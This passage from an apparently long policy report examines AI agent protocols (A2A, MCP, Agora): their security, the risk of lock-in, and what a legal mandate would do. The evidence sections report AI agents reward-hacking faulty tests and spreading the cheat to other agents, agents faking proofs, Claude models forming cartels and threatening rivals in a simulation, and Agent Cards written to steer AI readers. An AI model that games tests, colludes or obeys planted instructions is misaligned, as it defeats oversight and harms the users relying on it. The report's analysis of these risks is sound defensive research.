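| Contracts without competition | Require several bids | Little, because one supplier can't see whether others bid |
| Outdated prices | Check prices before renewal | Little, because the agent has authority to renew |
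| Changed bank details | Require a second person's approval | The supplier can confirm its details with a signed message |

The protocol helps most with orders that have already left the company. Even partial adoption would make detection likely, because only one supplier has to notice the problem. If 30% of suppliers check permissions and the agent sends ten improper orders to ten randomly chosen suppliers, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But the director's stop signal would reach only the suppliers that support it, so stopping every order would require nearly all of them to take part.

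### Evidence on warnings and cheating

Most of these benefits have been argued for but not yet demonstrated. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures need further development, and Chan and colleagues present theirs as research directions. Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that minimal shared standards would improve security because many people could examine and test the same design. They built software that applies their proposed standards to A2A and two other protocols, but this tests whether agents can work together, not whether they are safer. They oppose enforcing a single protocol because they think it would stifle innovation.

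The best experimental evidence for a benefit concerns warnings between agents, and it comes from a study that also shows how shared information can spread bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete, but an agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass.

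In the team experiment, agents could read the code that their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A label showed whether the automatic tests had accepted it. The main results were:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
| In a team, after seeing only honest work | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% |

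Vaid traced the 33% to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team's instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

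Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours but no acceptance labels. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

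Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the earlier cheat, but 82% did if it showed that the system had accepted it. In a test with one cheater and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A message in the team chat reduced cheating, but an honest agent's note in the shared record had almost no effect. A protocol that lets agents send warnings may therefore need to deliver them separately from the work, before other agents build on it.

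The results don't apply equally to every model. About 80% of the agents used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and didn't test MCP or A2A. The study shows that shared work can spread cheating, but not how often this happens in business.

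Google DeepMind saw a similar pattern in a group of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproven statement trivially true. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems within 27 minutes, according to the technology website tbreak. About 24% of the agents objected, and some warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating. This supports giving agents a way to request a pause. Cheaters could use it too, so a person or an independent system should probably decide whether to grant the request.

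### Collusion

There is also some evidence that agents collude. Anderson reports that Claude models formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without either. The cartels therefore resulted at least partly from this training, and a simulation can't show how common such behaviour would be in real markets.

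Preventing agents from communicating wouldn't necessarily prevent collusion. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by observing the market. Message logs wouldn't show this, although a monitor with price data might detect it. If agents make an explicit agreement through a common protocol, its logs could provide evidence of the collusion.

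Binding commitments could make cartels stronger, however. A cartel often collapses because each member can profit by secretly undercutting the others. A deposit that members lose if they cut prices would remove that temptation. A protocol that supports binding commitments would therefore need a way to refuse or cancel illegal ones.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that if common standards make agents very easy to connect, companies may adopt them faster than anyone can build the safeguards. A requirement that covered only the message format could make this worse, because it would encourage more connections without providing identifiers, reliable logs or a way to stop the agents.

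## Security and impersonation in AI agent protocols

Before acting on a message, an agent needs to verify that the named sender sent it, that the sender is entitled to make the request, and that the contents are correct. Each of these requires different evidence, and an agent that treats proof of one as proof of another can carry out a fraudulent request even though every check it ran passed.

### Origin, authority and truth

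Suppose the airline's agent receives a message asking it to cancel the traveller's flight to Lisbon because her meeting is off. A digital signature can show that the message came from her travel agent. An access token, a code that a login service issues and the sender attaches to each request, can show that the travel agent is allowed to cancel her bookings. Neither shows that the meeting is off. For some claims, an outside body can provide an attestation, a signed statement that it has checked a particular fact.

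| Evidence | Origin | Authority | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Yes, if the receiver knows whose key it is | Only if the owner has signed a permission | No |
| Access token | Partly, since a thief can use a stolen one | Yes, within the limits the issuer set | No |
| Attestation | Only for the attestation itself | No | Partly, for whatever the outside body checked |

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* that A2A sets no strict expiry time for tokens in sensitive operations, and that its tokens often allow more than the job requires. A leaked token may therefore let a thief do more, and for longer, than the owner intended.

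*A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide by Ghumare (2026), explains that a signature shows whether anyone has altered an Agent Card, but the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* is less careful, presenting signed cards as a way to verify identity. A fraudster can sign their own card, and even an honest signer's card can contain false information, just as honest ships can broadcast a false position.

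*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between origin and authority as a rule. An agent may use a message for some purpose only if the message is valid under the protocol and the task gives its sender authority for that purpose. In the paper's example, a coordinating agent asks a payment service whether a batch of payments has approval. The service may be genuine and its answer correctly formatted, but if it has no power to approve payments, the agent should not treat its "yes" as approval.

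To test what happens when agents overlook this, they ran 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel, using A2A and two other protocols. The tasks in each pair differed in one property that a misleading participant controlled. This participant had valid credentials and ordinary permissions, so it didn't need to break in. It often achieved its immediate aim, such as getting an agent to select the wrong service, in 90% or more of cases. But the share of these successes that led to real consequences ranged from 7.1% to 100%, because later agents sometimes asked for proof before acting.

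A defence that checked authority at each important handover reduced the share of attacks on finance tasks that achieved their immediate aim from 86.1% to 53.8%, though agents also completed fewer tasks. Linking records across agents had a larger effect, raising the score for identifying the culprit afterwards from 29.7% with the protocols' own logs to 95.5%, where 100% means perfect identification.

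### Eleven weaknesses in A2A

In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues published A2ABreak, an analysis of what can go wrong when everyone follows the A2A specification. They worked in three steps:

1. AI models divided the text of version 1.0 into 929 statements, each a definition or a rule. People checked the results before the next step.
2. The models combined the relevant statements into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions. A state is a condition such as "task in progress", and a transition is a permitted move from one state to another.
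3. The models searched the map for moves that lacked a security check, then tried to refute each suspected weakness. To survive, an attack had to use only permitted moves, and nothing in the specification could prevent it.

The analysis assumed that every party obeyed every rule and switched on every optional safeguard. This matters for a mandate, because even a law that made every optional safeguard compulsory would leave all eleven weaknesses open:

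| Stage | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Skills that nobody has verified; no clear rule on whose signing keys to trust |
| Initiation | Conversations that have no owner |
| Execution | Updates that continue after a client loses access; results that arrive in pieces without an integrity check; conflicting simultaneous requests; unverified addresses for notifications |
| Interruption | Login requests that widen an agent's permissions; identity lost along a delegation chain; agents that wait for each other in a circle; paused tasks with no time limit |

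Five search runs produced 17 suspected weaknesses. The automated check rejected one, and three authors reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules would prevent them. Excluding the duplicate, the tool's precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. For comparison, the researchers gave an AI model the specification without the map, and all nine of its suggestions were wrong.

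Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real weaknesses found, of 84.6%. With a precision of 73.3%, that score requires the tool to have missed nothing (2 × 0.733 × 1 ÷ 1.733 = 0.846), but nobody has a complete list of A2A's weaknesses, so the true share is unknown. The researchers also counted matters that the specification vaguely left to individual developers as gaps, so someone who thinks developers should decide those matters would count fewer than eleven weaknesses. The researchers confirmed three of the weaknesses with machine-checked mathematical models, but left attacks on running software to later work.

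The researchers proposed fixes to A2A's maintainers for the two flaws they considered most severe, the unowned conversations and the lost identity. The project's technical steering committee replied and is working with them on changes to the specification. The study doesn't report a completed fix.

### Gaps in the design

A coding error departs from the specification, and the developer can correct it without changing anyone else's software. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) reports such an error in the official server for CORAL, another agent protocol. The server accepted a connection with the wrong secret key in all 50 trials. By contrast, software can follow its protocol's specification exactly and still have the weaknesses described in A2ABreak, so it would pass a compliance test.

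#### Conversations without an owner

A2A groups related tasks into a "context", so that an agent can remember earlier parts of a conversation. Each task belongs to the client that created it, and as Ghumare notes, knowing a task's ID shouldn't be enough to read it. Contexts have no equivalent rule. If another customer of the airline learned the ID of the traveller's context, the specification wouldn't require the airline's agent to keep that customer out. The intruder might receive answers that reveal the traveller's plans, or add false information that affects her later requests.

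The proposed fix is to record who created each context and deny access to everyone else unless the creator shares it. An airline could do this on its own server without waiting for the specification to change.

#### Identity lost along a chain

Long delegation chains are risky because A2A checks identity only one connection at a time. Suppose the partner airline's agent, which is booking the connecting flight, delegates part of the job to yet another agent. If that last agent needs a login, its request travels back along the chain to the traveller, but A2A doesn't require the request to identify the agent that made it. She sees a request from her own travel agent and approves it. A dishonest agent in the middle could then keep the credential and use it for something else.

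Version 1.0 offers some protection by advising agents to send credentials through a separate channel, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read them. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the service issuing the credential still can't tell who asked for it or why. They propose a signed record that names the original user and each agent in the chain, and credentials that work only for the intended recipient. The airline can't fix this alone, since every agent in the chain has to pass on the record in the same form. That requires a shared rule, which is a real argument for standardisation.

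#### Self-declared skills

A2A doesn't verify the skills listed on an Agent Card, so a dishonest owner could claim expertise in medical records, receive confidential files from clients and return invented results without breaking the protocol's rules. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that clients ask for a third party's attestation before they delegate sensitive tasks. Each client would keep its own list of trusted attesters, since a fraudster could otherwise name an accomplice. Even then, the attestation would cover only what the agent could do when tested, so it wouldn't show how the agent handles a particular client's files.

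### Agent Cards that mislead the reader

The text of an Agent Card can be written to manipulate the AI model that reads it. In November 2026, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues described ten ways to do this. Some try to influence the client's choice of agent directly, through instructions to its AI model or unsupported boasts. Others misrepresent what the agent can do or hide suspicious text from automatic checks. A signature prevents none of these if the dishonest text comes from the key's owner.

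The 310 public cards in the study contain little evidence of serious attacks so far. Two reviewers judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and included text telling AI models that it "should be the top recommendation". This is closer to pushy advertising than to theft. But the reviewers judged only the text, so an agent with a card they judged harmless could still behave badly.

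#### How well AI judges detect manipulation

The checking system SecCard first confirms that a card has the required fields, then applies fixed rules that look for warning signs such as disguised letters or suspicious addresses. A separate AI model assesses the meaning of the text. This model has no tools or memory, so fooling it gives an attacker no access to anything else.

They tested nine AI models as judges on two sets of manipulated cards. For one, they took 60 harmless real cards and made ten altered versions of each, one for each kind of manipulation. With the originals, this gave 660 cards. For the other, an AI model wrote 260 manipulated cards from scratch. They also measured false alarms on the 282 harmless cards from the web:

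| AI judge | Synthetic cards detected | Altered real cards detected | False alarms on harmless public cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 97.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 92.3% | 28.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 88.0% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5% | 91.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.8% | 86.3% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.8% | 68.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.5% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
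| Phi-4 | 42.7% | 56.8% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 25.8% | 33.7% | 14.9% |

False alarms matter because most cards are harmless. GPT-5.5 flagged 39 of the 310 public cards, and 14 of those were harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 129 harmless ones, so a company that relied on it would turn away almost half of the honest agents.

Boasts were among the hardest manipulations to judge, probably because ordinary marketing is full of them. On the synthetic cards, GPT-5.5 caught 86% of the boasts, while Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo caught 17%. A rule requiring companies to screen Agent Cards with an AI judge would therefore guarantee very little unless it also set a minimum standard for the judge's performance.

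These tests measured whether a judge recognised manipulated text, not how often a card containing such text would deceive a working agent. Newer models may be better judges, but attackers can also use them to write more convincing cards.

### Comparing MCP with other protocols

MCP raises similar problems, because an AI model reads descriptions of tools much as it reads Agent Cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues think eight of their ten kinds of manipulation would carry over directly to MCP. The damage could be greater there, since some MCP tools run on the user's own computer and a server can change its list of tools during a session.

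Anbiaee and colleagues demonstrated one weakness by connecting an AI application to two MCP servers, one legitimate and one hostile, that each offered a payment tool with the same name. In one test, the application always used the server listed first. It chose the hostile server in none of 100 trials when the legitimate one came first, and in all 100 when the order was reversed. In another test, where the two tools had identical descriptions and the application chose between them at random, it picked the hostile server in 52 of 100 trials.

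The figure of 52 is about what a coin toss would give, so it is little guide to how often this happens in practice. The experiment does establish that MCP doesn't require proof of which company a tool belongs to. An application's developer can avoid the problem by specifying which server may handle payments, but the protocol doesn't require this.

The same researchers compared MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora, in which agents negotiate their own message formats. They rated twelve weaknesses by likelihood and impact, covering the set-up, operation and updating of each system. No protocol was low-risk throughout. MCP and Agora generally did worst, partly because they don't require checks on who provides a tool or document. A2A was in the middle, and ANP did better on identity because it gives each agent a cryptographic identifier. These ratings are expert judgements based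 on the protocols' designs, since there isn't yet enough data on real incidents.

Louck and colleagues judged A2A more harshly. They compared it with CORAL and IBM's former protocol, ACP, on a list of 14 weaknesses, and rated A2A vulnerable on all 12 that applied to it. But they judged A2A from published descriptions and tested software for the other two protocols, so their ranking isn't a like-for-like comparison. They also built the ACP test system and deliberately made its signature checks incomplete, to imitate a common mistake. Together, the two comparisons are much better evidence that all of these protocols have serious gaps than they are for any particular ranking.

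### One target or many

If every agent used the same protocol, an attacker who found a weakness in it could use that weakness against all of them. Lotfi and colleagues write that all compliant software inherits gaps in a specification. Having several protocols would limit the damage from any one gap but leave more protocols to defend.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose five equally popular protocols each have a 10% chance of a serious weakness coming to light in a given year, independently of one another. Now compare them with a single protocol that has the same 10% chance:

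| | Five protocols | One protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of agents affected per year | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that some agents are affected | 41% | 10% |
| Chance that all agents are affected | 0.001% | 10% |

A single protocol doesn't change the average annual harm, but it concentrates the harm in fewer and much worse years. Those years could be worse than estimated, because a company that needed to switch off its agents would have no unaffected alternative.

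The calculation probably overstates the benefit of diversity, though, because real protocols don't fail independently. Most of the Agent Card manipulations would also work against MCP, and Liu and colleagues found the same five classes of risk in all three protocols they studied. Combining protocols can also create new weaknesses. Anbiaee and colleagues warn that MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora rest on different assumptions about whom to trust, so an attacker could exploit the connection between two of them even if each is reasonably safe alone.

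#### Does a common protocol get better review?

Sharma and colleagues argue that many people can examine a shared design, and the history of OAuth, the login system that A2A relies on, supports this. Lotfi and colleagues cite a formal analysis of OAuth that discovered new attacks and proved important security properties. Few researchers would do that much work on one company's private format, and many couldn't because they wouldn't have access to it.

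AI has also made protocol reviews cheap. One complete run of A2ABreak cost $40.97 in AI fees, and a person needed about 15 minutes or less to check each finding. Cost is therefore hardly an obstacle to reviewing five public protocols. But attackers can run the same kind of search, so cheap review helps a common protocol only if its maintainers act on the results before attackers do.

#### How quickly a single fix spreads

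The maintainers can correct a specification once for everybody, but developers must install the correction before it protects anyone. In April 2014, for example, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a coding error in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that exposed roughly half a million websites. A corrected version came out the same day, but each website's operator still had to install it and replace any keys that might have leaked.

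A2A has the same delay. The Agentic AI Foundation says version 1.0 of the specification was final on 12 March 2026, but Ghumare reports that the finished JavaScript software kit was not released until 22 July. The project maintains kits for six programming languages and doesn't release them all at once. Each company then has to update its own agents. The kits also work with agents that use the older version 0.3, which makes the change easier but lets agents without the newer protections remain in use.

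### If the 2025 version of A2A had been compulsory

If a government had passed a law in mid-2025 requiring agents to use A2A as Google released it that April, companies would have had to rely on a protocol that lacked later security improvements. The April version had no field for a signature on an Agent Card. The field was added in July 2025, and exact rules for creating and checking the signature came only with version 1.0. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* also lists the removal of two outdated login methods and support for PKCE, which prevents someone who intercepts a login code from using it.

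A2A's developers didn't consider the protocol finished before version 1.0, which Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) calls the first stable version fully ready for production. Two of the maintainers said in a talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon EU (2026), a conference for agent developers, that the changes that made version 1.0 incompatible with older software were unavoidable.

The effect of the law would have depended on its wording. If it had named the April 2025 version, a company that moved entirely to the more secure version 1.0 would have broken the law. The company could have supported both versions, but its agents would still have had to communicate with agents that lacked the new protections. If the law had instead required "the current version", companies would have had to switch in March 2026, four months before JavaScript developers had a finished official kit. The maintainers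 could also have changed every company's legal duties by releasing a new version.

A mandate might have had some security benefits. A2ABreak appeared 17 months after A2A's release, and researchers would probably have examined the protocol sooner if every company had to use it. Legislators also rarely act within 17 months, and if companies had then received even a fraction of the notice that aircraft owners had for ADS-B Out, version 1.0 would have been ready before the deadline. But Lotfi and colleagues found their eleven weaknesses in version 1.0, so waiting for a stable release wouldn't have been enough.

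Voluntary adoption kept the damage from these early mistakes fairly small. Very few companies had published an A2A agent for strangers to use when version 1.0 came out, so the incompatible changes mainly inconvenienced developers. If the law had already required every airline and bank to use the 2025 version, the maintainers would have had far more reason to avoid those changes, and replacing the flawed version would have been much harder.

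## Lock-in with and without a mandate

Lock-in is dependence on a supplier or standard that persists because switching is expensive or difficult, even when something better exists. A law that froze A2A in its 2025 form would have locked every company into the same flawed design. But without a common standard, companies can also get locked into one supplier's agents, and a mandate is one way to prevent that.

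### Tied to a supplier or to a standard

Suppose a hotel chain uses one company's AI agents for bookings and has connected them to its partners through that company's private format. A rival offers equally good agents, but rebuilding the connections would cost €24,000. If the chain plans two years ahead, its current supplier can charge up to €1,000 a month more than the rival before switching would save the chain money. If a common format cut the cost of rebuilding to €2,400, the supplier could charge only €100 a month more.

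Sharma and colleagues expect this kind of dependence if agent protocols remain incompatible. They compare agents to messaging apps such as iMessage, WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram, which each have their own message format and identity system and are largely incompatible.

A compulsory standard reduces this risk but creates the risk that the law will require a bad protocol. The hotel chain can pay €24,000 to leave a bad supplier, but it would have to keep using a bad protocol for as long as the law required it.

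From August 1990, the US government required federal agencies buying networking products to choose ones that supported OSI, a family of protocols designed by international standards bodies. Most agencies kept using TCP/IP, the protocol family that runs today's internet, because it already worked and cost less. The government dropped the requirement in 1995. Sharma and colleagues cite OSI's failure as a reason not to enforce a single agent protocol. However, the US mandate did little lasting harm because it covered what agencies bought rather than what they used. A ban on TCP/IP could have cut agencies off from the growing internet.

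### Why nobody switches first

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In 1985 the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed that expectations can decide which of two competing networks wins, because people join the one they expect others to join. They also found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while smaller firms tend to want it. The leading supplier of AI agents may therefore profit from a private format even if its customers would be better off with a common one.

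In the same year, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether an industry could get stuck with an old standard when every firm preferred a new one. Suppose firms A and B both use an old protocol, and a safer one appears. The table shows their yearly profits in millions of euros, with A's first:

| | B keeps the old protocol | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old protocol | 4, 4 | 3, 1 |
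| A switches | 1, 3 | 6, 6 |

Each firm earns the most if both switch. But a firm that switches alone earns only 1, because it can no longer exchange messages with the other.

If both firms knew all these figures, A could safely switch first, because B would then earn 6 by following and only 3 by staying. Farrell and Saloner showed that firms can fail to switch when they are unsure of each other's preferences. If A switches first, it earns 6 if B follows and 1 if B doesn't, compared with 4 if neither switches. A should therefore switch only if it thinks the chance that B will follow is at least 60% (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4). If each firm puts the chance at 50%, both keep the old protocol, although either would have followed the other. In practice, they would want to be even surer, because a firm that waits may be able to follow without taking the risk. This is the same excess inertia that discourages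 drivers from buying V2V devices.

Firms that want the same thing can solve the problem by talking, and a standards body gives them a place to do so. Farrell and Saloner found that talking can increase inertia when preferences differ, because a firm that likes the old standard can make clear that it won't switch. A mandate with a firm date would overcome that resistance. But in 1986 Farrell and Saloner described the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which an industry switches even though the users it leaves behind lose more than the others gain. The agencies that had bought DSRC equipment bore a loss of this kind, whether or not the change was worthwhile overall.

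### The Border Gateway Protocol

The internet depends on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which engineers have known for decades is insecure and still can't replace. The internet is made up of more than 70,000 separate networks, run by phone companies, universities and other organisations. These networks use BGP to exchange information about which internet addresses they can reach. When a network announces a block of addresses, its neighbours pass the announcement on, and traffic for those addresses starts flowing to it.

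BGP dates from 1989, when many network operators knew and trusted one another. It doesn't verify that a network has any right to the addresses it announces, or that the path in the announcement is genuine. On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a route for 256 of YouTube's addresses, and the announcement leaked abroad. YouTube had announced the same addresses as part of a block of 1,024, but routers use the announcement that covers the smaller block, so much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan. Many people couldn't reach the site for about two hours. In April 2018, thieves used the same weakness to divert traffic meant for an Amazon service that looks up web addresses, and stole about $150,000 in cryptocurrency.

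Replacing BGP would be like the two-firm problem with 70,000 firms, since a network that stopped using it would lose contact with the rest. Engineers have instead added protections to BGP. How fast networks adopt each one has depended heavily on whether a network can benefit from it even if others don't adopt it.

The most successful is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record that names the network allowed to announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that contradict the record. A network can start without waiting for its neighbours.

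BGPsec, a standard since 2017 that hardly any networks use, would also prove that the path is genuine. Each network signs the announcement before passing it on, so a single network without BGPsec breaks the chain of signatures. If half of all networks supported it, only 6% of paths through four randomly chosen networks would have a complete set of signatures (0.5⁴). At 90% support, 66% would.

In May 2024, 16 years after the YouTube incident, RPKI records covered more than half of the routes for IPv4, the older type of internet address. Coverage has grown since then, and most of the largest carriers reject routes that contradict a record. But an attacker can still pass the check by announcing a false path that ends at the right network. Registries and equipment makers have begun to support a newer scheme, ASPA, in which each network publishes a signed list of its suppliers. ASPA would expose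 many false paths even if only some networks took part.

RPKI has also introduced a new way for networks to fail. In January 2024, an intruder with a stolen password changed the records of the Spanish operator Orange España, and many of its customers lost internet access for several hours.

Networks became locked in to BGP's insecure design even though no law required them to use it, so avoiding a mandate doesn't prevent lock-in. A mandate could have made matters worse by fixing an early version in law, or better by setting a deadline for RPKI. The more useful guide for AI agents is the difference between RPKI, which a network can use to reject false routes by itself, and BGPsec, which depends on every network along a route. One company can refuse unsigned Agent Cards by itself, so that check could spread gradually. A signed record of the delegation chain would fix one of A2A's weaknesses,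 but it depends on every agent in the chain and probably won't spread without a common deadline.

### When the cryptography has to change

A protocol that checks every signature can still become insecure if someone finds a flaw in the mathematics behind the signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so a regulator can't tell from the statement which agent protocols are affected, if any. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a set of algorithms meant to resist quantum computers.

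Both companies nevertheless moved up their plans to replace their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and scheduled critical systems earlier still. Three days earlier, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed US guidance to adopt NIST's new standards as soon as possible, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

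Regulators usually work slowly, and many aircraft fly for more than 25 years. A rule that named one signature algorithm could easily remain in force after the algorithm stopped being secure. Naming a newer algorithm wouldn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era. The attack put no production system at risk, but the next one might weaken a scheme that is already in use.

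A protocol with replaceable cryptography can change algorithms in three steps:

1. Developers update receivers so that they can check both the old and new signatures.
2. Senders sign each message with both algorithms, so receivers that haven't been updated still work.
3. On a fixed date, receivers stop accepting messages that have only the old signature.

The last step is essential, because a forger who can break the old algorithm will keep using it as long as receivers accept it.

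The message format also needs room for a longer signature. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, while the shortest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, takes 2,420. The difference matters little to an AI agent with a web connection. But a signed AIS position report would grow from about three time slots to more than 75, so ships would have to send the signatures over a different channel or use a scheme with shorter ones.

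Each message must also name its algorithm, as signed Agent Cards already do, but the receiver shouldn't trust the label alone. In 2015 security researchers revealed that some software for checking login tokens accepted forged tokens labeled "none", meaning no signature was needed. Receivers therefore need their own list of acceptable algorithms. A regulator could require them to follow a list that NIST keeps up to date, instead of writing a specific algorithm into law.

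### Can AI models translate instead?

If AI models can translate between any two formats, companies may not need a single protocol, and there would be less reason to risk mandating a bad one. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that models make this interoperability cheap and very hard to prevent. A model can read two companies' formats and write the code that connects them. If a company has no API, an agent can use its website as a person would. On WebArena, a test on realistic websites, the best score rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%.

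This weakens the argument based on how many connectors are needed without a common format, since that number matters much less if a model can write each connector in a minute.

#### How Agora works

Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, tested a similar idea with Agora, in which agents create their own formats when they need them. In one demonstration, a London tour company's agent wanted forecasts from a weather service's agent:

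1. The tour agent asked for a forecast in ordinary English, and the weather agent's model wrote a reply.
2. Because using a model for every message was expensive, the two agents negotiated a fixed format. The request would contain a place and a date, and the reply would give the temperature in Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four weather conditions.
3. They recorded the format in a document, and each agent wrote code to handle it.
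4. From then on, each request included the document's hash, which told the receiver which format to use. An unfamiliar agent could download the document and learn the format too.

Negotiating the format and writing the code cost $0.043, compared with $0.020 for an average exchange in English, so the format paid for itself by the third use. In a larger demonstration with 100 agents, 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with English alone. Models have become much cheaper since then, so the savings would now be smaller in dollars. More importantly, the agents agreed on working formats without a standards body.

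#### Errors and delays

The main technical risk is a translation that looks right but isn't. *SAGAI-MID* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) tested six AI models on ten translation tasks, such as converting weather data from an old format to a new one. The best setup produced an exactly correct result 90% of the time. The models almost always matched the right fields but sometimes entered the wrong values. They were right only about half the time on a task that involved converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A format check might not catch such an error, because a wrong temperature is still a valid number.

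Errors also accumulate. If a booking passes through three independent translations that are each 90% reliable, all three will be correct only 73% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, and ten tasks are too few to give a precise error rate. But specialist data can be harder. *ConStruM* (2026) reports accuracy of about 62% on one benchmark and 68% on another for matching fields in medical records to a common format.

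In Larsen and Moghaddam's tests, the first translation between two formats took roughly 10 to 104 seconds. The system could then save the translation code and reuse it in under a thousandth of a second. This solves the speed problem for agents that communicate regularly, but an error in the saved code would repeat until someone noticed it.

#### Access and liability

Translation also doesn't help if a rival refuses access. In March 2026 a US court temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's website, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). On 4 August an appeals court lifted the ban. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts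 Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The appeals court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling supports Marro and Torr's view that closed platforms will find it hard to keep agents out. But the ruling concerned a temporary ban, and stopping a company from using one law to exclude agents is different from requiring it to accept them. Websites can also still try to block agents with technical tools. Marro and Torr mention one from Cloudflare, an internet security company, that leads suspected AI crawlers through pages of nonsense.

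Translation also makes it harder to decide who is liable for a mistake. Suppose the airline's agent quotes a fare of $340, a translator changes it to €340, and the travel agent pays too much. The airline sent a correct message, and the travel agent acted correctly on what it received. If they shared a common format, an investigator could compare each message with the specification to see who had departed from it. When a translator is involved, the companies would also have to establish who chose it and who should have checked its work. Companies that deal with each other regularly can settle this in a contract, but those whose agents meet for the first time may not have one.

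Marro and Torr acknowledge most of these risks, including silent data errors and legal uncertainty. They also warn that users could instead become locked in to the company that supplies the translating agent. If a hotel chain relied on one firm's agent to communicate with all its partners, that firm could raise its prices much as the owner of a private format could. Partly for this reason, they want open protocols as well as translators. Sharma and colleagues are more sceptical because translators can break when either format changes and give attackers another target. They cite the software "bridges" between blockchains, which attackers have exploited.

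#### Signals that need one meaning

The case for translation is weakest where all recipients must understand a message the same way. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an "emergency task", which a factory robot could take to mean shutting down and a delivery robot could take to mean delivering faster. Translating the words perfectly wouldn't prevent this misunderstanding.

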